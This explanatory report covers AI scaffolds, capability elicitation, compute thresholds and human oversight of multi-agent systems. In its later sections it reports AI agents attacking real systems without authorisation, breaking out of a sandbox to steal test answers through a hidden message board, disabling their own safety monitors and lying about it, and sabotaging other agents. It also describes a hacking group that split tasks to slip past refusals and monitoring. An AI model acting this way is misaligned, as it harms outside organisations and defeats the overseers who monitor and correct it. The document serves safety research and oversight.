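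McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because they used one simple scaffold and did not adapt it to each benchmark. They recommend reporting performance as a curve across budgets. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, readers can see that the final score is not the model's limit. The curves were still rising for all ten models on AISI's main set of cybersecurity tasks.

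### Purpose-built scaffolds in hazardous domains

Cybersecurity has many purpose-built scaffolds. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a range from simple act-and-observe loops to systems that combine large sets of tools, several models and human feedback. Later studies have repeatedly gotten much better results from models that had performed poorly in earlier ones. Palisade Research's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) gives three possible reasons: people learn how to use a model, they put in more effort, or they get lucky.

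Palisade's remedy was to run AI tracks at two hacking contests, where teams competed to get the best performance from AI on simulated security problems. Choosing the best of many entries overstates how well a typical user would do, and some of the winner's lead may be luck. It is still a reasonable way to look for the upper end of the risk, because attackers can copy whichever published method works best.

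At least one later model has needed less specialised help. A newer test version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. AISI ran the 20-hour exercise with a general set-up much like the one in the table above, so the model did not need a scaffold designed for the exercise. The result does not show whether such a scaffold would have let an older model succeed. If it would have, tests with the general set-up detected the danger too late.

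In 2023, Boiko and colleagues built a chemistry agent that combined several GPT-4 calls with web search, equipment manuals and laboratory robots. It planned and carried out experiments, including the synthesis of several substances. The tools clearly made the system more capable, but it is less clear how much the arrangement of the calls contributed.

AISI tested agents with search and code tools on a routine genetic engineering design task. By 2025, given general instructions, the agents could find the necessary material in online databases, but they still struggled to complete the whole design. AISI says the potential time savings come mainly from agents' ability to gather information and use specialised software. Its published results compare successive models with tools, so they don't show what each model could do without tools.

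A similar problem affects tests of whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on related tasks, and the agents generally completed the easiest tasks and none of the hardest. The success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but models, scaffolds and reasoning methods all improved during that time. AISI also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the tests with a different scaffold.

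### The 2023 estimates of improvement without retraining

The first systematic attempt to put scaffolds and other additions on one scale came early in the development of agents. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the addition, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is

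C′ / C.

For example, a tree-searching agent called LATS let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. By common estimates, GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 10. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They calculated such figures from published results, and these are some of their estimates:

| Addition to the model | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per use |
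|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the answer | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| LATS, a tree-searching agent | More than 10 on programming problems | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | 200 times |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tasks, none on translation | About the same |

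Most of the additions studied had a gain above 5, and any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people could therefore improve a model that only a few companies could afford to train.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in individual figures, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well, and because a high gain may only mean that extra training helps little on that benchmark. The measure is undefined for many agents. If no amount of training would let a language model browse the web without a browser, for example, C′ does not exist.

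The estimates now look less reliable as a measure of what scaffolds add. The comparison between LATS and GPT-4 gave LATS about 80 times as many calls, and later experiments have shown that a scaffold's advantage often shrinks at equal compute. Current models also write out their reasoning by default, so the baseline now includes that gain. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from written reasoning in newer models, though they expected larger models to benefit more from additions of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues' results support that expectation for long runs but not for parallel attempts.

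Their advice on safety tests has held up better. They recommended testing models with the best additions available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a buffer by taking protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic had such a buffer in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. AISI found that extra tokens alone can raise a time horizon from 2 hours to 14, which suggests that the buffer may have to be large.

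### Developers' frameworks, the EU code and California's law

Many developers now have safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. Some of these cover scaffolds explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises to test models with fine-tuning, better prompts, tools or "a multi-agent setup", and to scale the effort to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave this part 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning.

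Companies have differed in how much they report about their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared documents on recent models from eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds, tools and extra inference compute, although OpenAI did not specify which tests used which scaffolds and prompts. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, even though Meta and xAI had safety frameworks by then. AISI says that leading developers now report results across several budgets.

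Outside testers often rely on what the developer tells them. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. It tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, and both seemed to do worse than METR's standard one. These results make a large elicitation gap less likely, but they cannot rule out a better scaffold that nobody has built yet.

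The EU's code covers the gap in more detail than the other documents here. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and not to the systems people build with them. But its preamble says risk assessments should include, where reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the software around the model and the compute available when people use it.

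Several commitments follow from this:

- Tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers and the way people will probably use the model. The examples include scaffolds, tools and inference compute.
- Developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to allow for tests that brought out too little of the model's ability and for improvements after the assessment.
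- After release, developers must keep gathering information about what the model can do. If they sell products built on the model, they have to monitor it inside those products too.
- Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe how they elicited the model's abilities, what they assumed about its use in larger systems, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine their decision to release it.

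The main weakness of these commitments is that they set no numbers for the token budget or the margin. A developer could test with 2 million tokens and call that foreseeable use, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it was enough. The code is also voluntary, since developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

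A safety margin matters most for open-weight models. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict access or add safeguards. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the margin has to cover all later improvements in scaffolds and falls in the price of computation.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must release transparency reports and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. The law therefore appears to let developers largely choose the scaffold and token budget for their evaluations.

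SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the model. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so it presumably adds nothing to the total. If fine-tuning adds 1%, as Davidson and colleagues estimated, a total of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would rise only to 5.05 × 10²⁵, however much the model's performance improved.

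### Do training-compute thresholds still work?

The EU AI Act uses a similar trigger, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference compute could undermine this approach, because a model below the threshold may perform like one above it when run with more compute. Ord offers a rule of thumb, based on earlier research, that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute.

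With this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference compute would perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations.

That is above both thresholds, but much smaller increases could also matter. A 20-fold increase, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, is equivalent under the rule to about eight times as much training compute. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 in AISI's tests, so the price would not keep many people from trying it.

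Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping after a while, so an older model with 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. AISI's results partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on the 20-hour exercise, levelled off early, while most of the newer models were still improving at the budget limit. Inference compute therefore can't simply replace a better model. But a better model does not always need more training compute, and developers keep finding ways to make use of longer runs.

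Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds are meant to select which models need a closer look. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this debate and concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first screen but cannot regulate what happens after training. The review covers a stronger critic, Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to rely on. It also covers Erben and colleagues, who defend the EU threshold and propose ways to measure and update it, but leave inference as an open problem.

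The EU code strengthens the case for a first screen. It calls for tests with realistic scaffolds and budgets once a model crosses the threshold, which leaves a gap for models that never cross it. The California Legislature raised a similar concern in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

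One fix would be to count inference compute as well, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for measures of performance. Ord points out that current thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas this one would depend on how each person used a model. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord also considers a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would still depend only on the model, but it would be more complicated, and reasoning models are now so common that it could cover a great many of them.

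Regulators could instead monitor large-scale use of computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that some broader form of compute regulation will be necessary, because using a lot of compute improves capabilities fairly reliably. But such monitoring would be more intrusive than monitoring large training runs, since someone would have to find out what the computation was for. Advances in distributed computing would also make it less effective.

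Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative company and users with limited skills. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state running its own models, and a cloud provider's controls do not affect someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

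## Deployed systems: what layering does to human oversight

Tests before release can cover only some of the scaffolds people will build, so human oversight has to continue while a system is in use. People need to be able to tell what the system is doing, understand why, and stop it in time. Layering could help, because much of what passes between model calls is ordinary text. But it could also produce more text than anyone can read, and divide a harmful plan into parts that each look harmless.

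### The case for readable parts

The argument that divided systems are safer is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services rather than one agent with broad goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and people could test it separately. The services might collude against their users, but Drexler thought developers could prevent this by making the services different from one another and restricting their communication.

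Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument about language-model agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). If developers train an agent by trial and error, its goals are in its weights, where nobody can read them, and they may not be the intended ones. The language agents in the paper store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so a person can set the goal by writing it down and check the plan by reading it.

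Seth Herd developed the idea on the forum LessWrong in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), and later proposed having a separate model call review an agent's plans before the agent acts. Codex now has such a reviewer for commands that need approval. More recently, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argued in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should embrace limited resources and the division of work among agents.

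Layering can give people more chances to oversee the work. In the online-shop example, a person could read the orchestrator's plan, refuse the package download and see the failed gift-card test, whereas a single call would have returned only a finished patch. But these chances depend on the work staying divided. Anthropic dropped the sprints from its web-application scaffold when a newer model no longer needed them, and training can move planning into the weights. As models do more in one long stretch, there are fewer handovers to inspect. The plan may still appear in the model's written reasoning, but that helps only if the reasoning reliably reflects what the model does.

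### Whether the reasoning matches the behaviour

Training could accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would overestimate the improvement.

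A scaffold could create similar pressure. If a reviewer rejects bad plans and the developer then trains the model on the accepted ones, the model may learn to write plans that look acceptable. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson likewise argues that when model graders are added to the training of agent teams, models have an incentive to hide bad behaviour from the grader as long as that behaviour still earns a high reward.

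Visible reasoning can also mislead. In a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 gained access to real systems while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what the model believed. It then edited the evidence in the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and reran the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often in its reasoning, but its actions hardly changed. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies that saw the same tool results without the earlier history were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system.

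When Anthropic tested its monitors on the record of this run, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic already knew what they needed to catch. A reviewer who reads only an agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic still needed the written record to rerun the model from chosen points and discover the mismatch.

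### More text than people can read

The team of 1,000 agents that repeated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about two billion tokens in under 29 hours, or around five million pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb. Nobody could have read that much during the run, so the safety measures had to be automatic. As Martin describes, each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and could reach the outside only through a gateway to the model, the shared code and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions.

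Anthropic combined these measures because it considers no single layer sufficient to contain a team of agents. The experiment suggests that agents can do ambitious work under strict controls, at least in mathematics, where they don't need the internet and a proof checker verifies the result. It is weaker evidence that the controls would stop agents that tried to get around them. A team negotiating contracts or maintaining websites would also need far more access.

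Reading the records afterwards is no easier. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken people about 77 working years. A minute would have been too short, because the runs in the known incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

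Most oversight of large systems will therefore involve models reading the work of other models. As with verifiers, this works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

### Safety scores inside a scaffold

Developers usually measure a model's safety by sending it questions directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether those results hold when the model works inside a scaffold. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The study scored 60,112 responses, and the table shows the average change from asking the model directly.

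| Scaffold | How it worked | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Up to five rounds with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second call looked for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first could revise | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model split the question, answered the parts separately and combined the answers | −7.3 |

The map-reduce result amounts to about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The main suspected cause is that most of the questions were multiple choice, but the calls that worked on the parts usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras found that removing the options and scoring the free-form answer with a model could by itself change a safety score by 5 to 20 points. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the change in the questions rather than less safe behaviour.

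Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the flattery benchmark with map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. A developer could not have predicted either change from the other model's results.

The small effect of ReAct is not very reassuring, because the model made a second call only if it used a tool, which it did in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had this information. The other runs were little different from direct questions. The critic is a more direct test of putting checks between parts. On average, a second call with instructions to look for safety problems did not help, but this depends on the analysis, since about three quarters of 384 alternative analyses found a significant improvement.

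These benchmarks measure answers to questions, so they can't show whether an agent with access to a company's systems will delete the wrong files. A scaffold that has no effect on bias scores could still make such an accident more likely.

### Teams of well-behaved agents

Dividing a task can also remove the context that makes a model refuse. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, compared single agents with teams on ten business consulting tasks and two software projects in which profit or popularity conflicted with ethics. In all twelve, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

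In one task, agents had to find ways to make a bank's consumer loans more profitable. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent recognised that predatory lending would be the most lucrative approach and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

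The records suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, completed them without considering what the whole plan was for. Agents that raised ethical concerns sometimes had their emails ignored, or other agents left them out of later conversations. A person reading any one agent's work might have seen nothing wrong with it.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller gap on the consulting tasks. Changing the team's structure, for example from a flat group to a hierarchy, made little difference. The tasks were designed so that no solution could fully achieve both goals, and ordinary work may involve fewer such conflicts.

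People can exploit the same weakness on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for an espionage campaign by dividing the work into harmless-looking subtasks for separate sub-agents. According to Anderson, this got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Drexler's bounded tasks make each part easier to test, but they can also hide the purpose of the whole, so a person or program has to review the parts together.

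*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex were easier to attack when they delegated work to a weaker model. Agents in a team can also work against each other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents in the same codebase slightly different goals: some had to convert it to one programming language and some to another. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage.

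### Which part failed in three incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for. Such incidents can result from poor judgement by the model, overly broad permissions, bad instructions or a badly configured environment. Each of the three cases below had more than one of these causes.

**Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.** Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to retrieve secret data from a simulated target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models could target. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic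 puts on its released models, as is usual in such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have helped. Another model stopped after identifying the systems as real, but continued in most reruns.

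Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one at AISI, to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Isolating the environment properly would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the AISI case suggests the configuration was not the whole problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

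In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the tests. Anderson reports that the agents set up a hidden message board, shared methods on it and cited one another's actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. OpenAI once cleared the message board without recognizing it, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

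OpenAI believes that training models to work as sub-agents made them more likely to defer to other agents. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have amplified bad behaviour without causing it. The case is still a problem for Drexler's argument about collusion, which requires developers to control how the parts communicate, because the agents found a channel that nobody had intended. No monitor was reading their messages and reasoning at the time, although both were readable.

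The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring systems during internal programming work. One, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off. It could not determine whether the two agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

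| Incident | Model's judgement | Permissions | Instructions | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Discounted or misread signs that an attack was out of bounds | Released models' safeguards were off | Wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets | Open internet connection |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Treated other agents' actions as a reason to continue | Monitoring was off | Few public details | Isolation that agents could break |
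| OpenAI's disabled monitors | Removed safety checks, with one false denial | Agents could change their own monitoring | In one case, a routine rule that the agent may have applied too broadly | Ordinary internal programming work |

Permissions are usually the easiest of these to fix. A monitor is a poor check on an agent that can remove it, whatever the agent's reasons. Limits on tools also have to cover indirect routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some in which Claude used outside services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

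Only the Hugging Face incident clearly depended on several agents working together. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single instance of Claude, with no sign of coordination. A capable model in a plain loop, with tools, internet access and many hours to work, was enough, so removing the orchestrators and sub-agents from a system would not remove this kind of risk. Anderson also cites an Anthropic comparison in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate ones for the same number of tokens, though a team can act faster than defenders respond.

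Newer models are not consistently safer. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Unknown rates and growing exposure

Disclosed incidents show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate in AISI's test was about one in five, nearly 5,000 times as high. Neither rate shows how often failures happen in ordinary use, because both come from tests that asked a model to attack something with its safeguards off. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents used accounts that agents in other runs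 had created.

Reviews also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, so the company did not find a January incident until August. Its larger search found nothing else as serious, but that search began by filtering for signs of internet access and would probably have missed harmful behaviour inside a company's own network. Companies that look harder and publish more will appear to have more incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted after the July disclosures that two in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

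To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents are running, with what access, and how many runs pass without trouble. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that companies publish little information about how agents are developed and deployed. The best public data on what agents can reach may be AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a survey of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

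Over that period, tools that change something outside the model, for example by running code or controlling a browser, grew from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads. General-purpose tools for open settings such as the web grew from 41% to 50%. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. AI helped write 55% of the new packages in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

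Software development still accounted for 90% of downloads. The survey covers only public tools, and a download does not show whether anyone used the tool, how much freedom the agent had or whether a person approved its actions. But it suggests that the potential damage from a bad decision is growing. Anthropic's own practices have changed in the same direction. According to its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that a single failure could now do more damage.
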